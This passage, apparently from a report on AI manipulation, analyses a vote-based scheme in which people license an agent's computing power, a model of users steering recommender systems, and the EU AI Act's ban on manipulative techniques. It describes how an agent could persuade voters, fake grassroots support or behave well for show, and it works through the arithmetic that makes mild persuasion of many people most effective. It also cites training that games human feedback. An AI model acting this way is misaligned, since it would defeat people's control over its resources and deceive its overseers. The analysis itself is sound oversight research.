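The people an agent affects could also decide whether it keeps running. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, model a system in which votes release computing power. In each period, verified people spend a special currency either to authorise the agent or to halt it. The agent has no currency of its own. If the people on one side contribute c_1, c_2 and so on, that side's strength is

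S = (√c_1 + √c_2 + …)²

This formula favours many small contributors over a few large ones. In the paper's example, five supporters give 4 each and one objector gives 36. The objector has spent more (36 against 20), but the supporters win by 100 to 36.

The agent may start only if it has passed a separate safety check, its support reaches a minimum, and its support exceeds the opposition by a set margin. A smaller margin is enough to keep it running. A larger margin gives it more computing power, up to a safety ceiling that votes can't raise. The result is a signed licence that the chip checks, so the agent stops when its budget or its licence runs out.

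Chandra and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the decision follows people's real preferences, weighted by this formula. If the agent has changed those preferences, the decision follows the changed ones. Chandra and colleagues call this the central open problem. An agent can persuade voters, fake grassroots support or behave well for show, and then gain computing power through the vote it has influenced.

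The formula makes mild persuasion of many people especially effective. Suppose the agent has the five supporters from the example and talks ten indifferent people into giving 1 each. Its total contributions rise from 20 to 30, but its strength rises from 100 to 400. A single new supporter giving 10 would have raised its strength to only 173.

The paper defines a system as δ-robust if the vote gives the same result as an honest vote whenever the agent has shifted people's valuations by no more than δ. Nothing in the model keeps the agent within δ, and Chandra and colleagues don't prove that their system is robust for any value of δ. Even a tiny shift can reverse a close honest vote, so the system can at best be robust for votes that aren't close.

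One partial protection is a bond that the company running the agent posts, and loses if an investigation confirms that the agent caused harm. The investigation is based on what happened, so an agent can't escape it by being popular. This works for questions such as whether the power stayed on, but it works badly for harm that is diffuse, delayed or disputed, and a gradual change in what voters want is all three. Chandra and colleagues also consider the system a poor fit for consumer chatbots and personal assistants, though it would suit a town's resource-allocation agent well.

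Shielding voters from the agent wouldn't solve the problem either, because they need contact with it to vote sensibly. Its past behaviour is among their best evidence about whether to trust it.

### What users can do themselves

People can also try to steer a system through their own behaviour. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how farsighted they must be to succeed. In the model, a system maximises engagement, and a user's deliberate side decides whether to engage with each item while an impulsive side decides for how long. In one example, a user wants calm music while working but is easily distracted by a favourite singer. The singer's songs keep the user listening longer, so the system tends to play them.

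The user can refuse the singer's songs to show what they want, but then gets nothing from those recommendations. Let r_b be the value of calm music to the user and r_a the lower value of the singer's songs. If most other users prefer the singer, refusing is worthwhile only when

user's horizon > r_b / (r_b − r_a)

The horizon is roughly how many recommendations ahead the user considers. If calm music is worth 10 to a user and the singer 8, the user must look more than 5 recommendations ahead for steering the system to be worthwhile. If the singer is worth 9.5, the user must look more than 20 ahead. A less patient user plays whatever the system favors. Steering is much easier when enough other users share the user's taste.

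A costly signal shortens the required horizon. Suppose the user can click a small button to show disinterest, at a cost of c. People who prefer the singer have no reason to click it, so a click tells the system what kind of user this is without the user having to refuse every song. If q is the typical listening time for calm music divided by that for the singer, the condition becomes

user's horizon > (r_b − q × r_a + c) / (r_b − r_a)

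If the values are 10 and 8, the cost is 1, and the singer holds attention twice as long, the required horizon falls from 5 to 3.5.

These results are purely theoretical. Shirali assumes that users know what is good for them, that their interests stay fixed during a session, and that the system knows how each type of user behaves. The model therefore applies to people who know what they want but struggle to convey it. If the system has already changed what someone wants, that person would use the same button to ask for more of what they now want.

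### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulation outright. Article 5(1)(a) applies when four conditions hold together:

- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
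- The resulting behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The ban has applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

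The European Commission reads the ban as covering systems that learn to manipulate without anyone intending it. Its 2025 guidelines give the gaming of human feedback in training as an example. They make an exception for incidental manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions against significant harm. The guidelines aren't binding (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025), and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

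The ban could well cover a released chatbot that learned to encourage users' gambling or theft, but it probably wouldn't cover a mediator that talked five residents into a flood budget of 0.9. Lawful persuasion is outside the ban, and the guidelines describe significant harm mainly as physical, psychological, financial or economic. A change in what people want doesn't count as harm in itself, so a regulator would have to show that the change led to harm.
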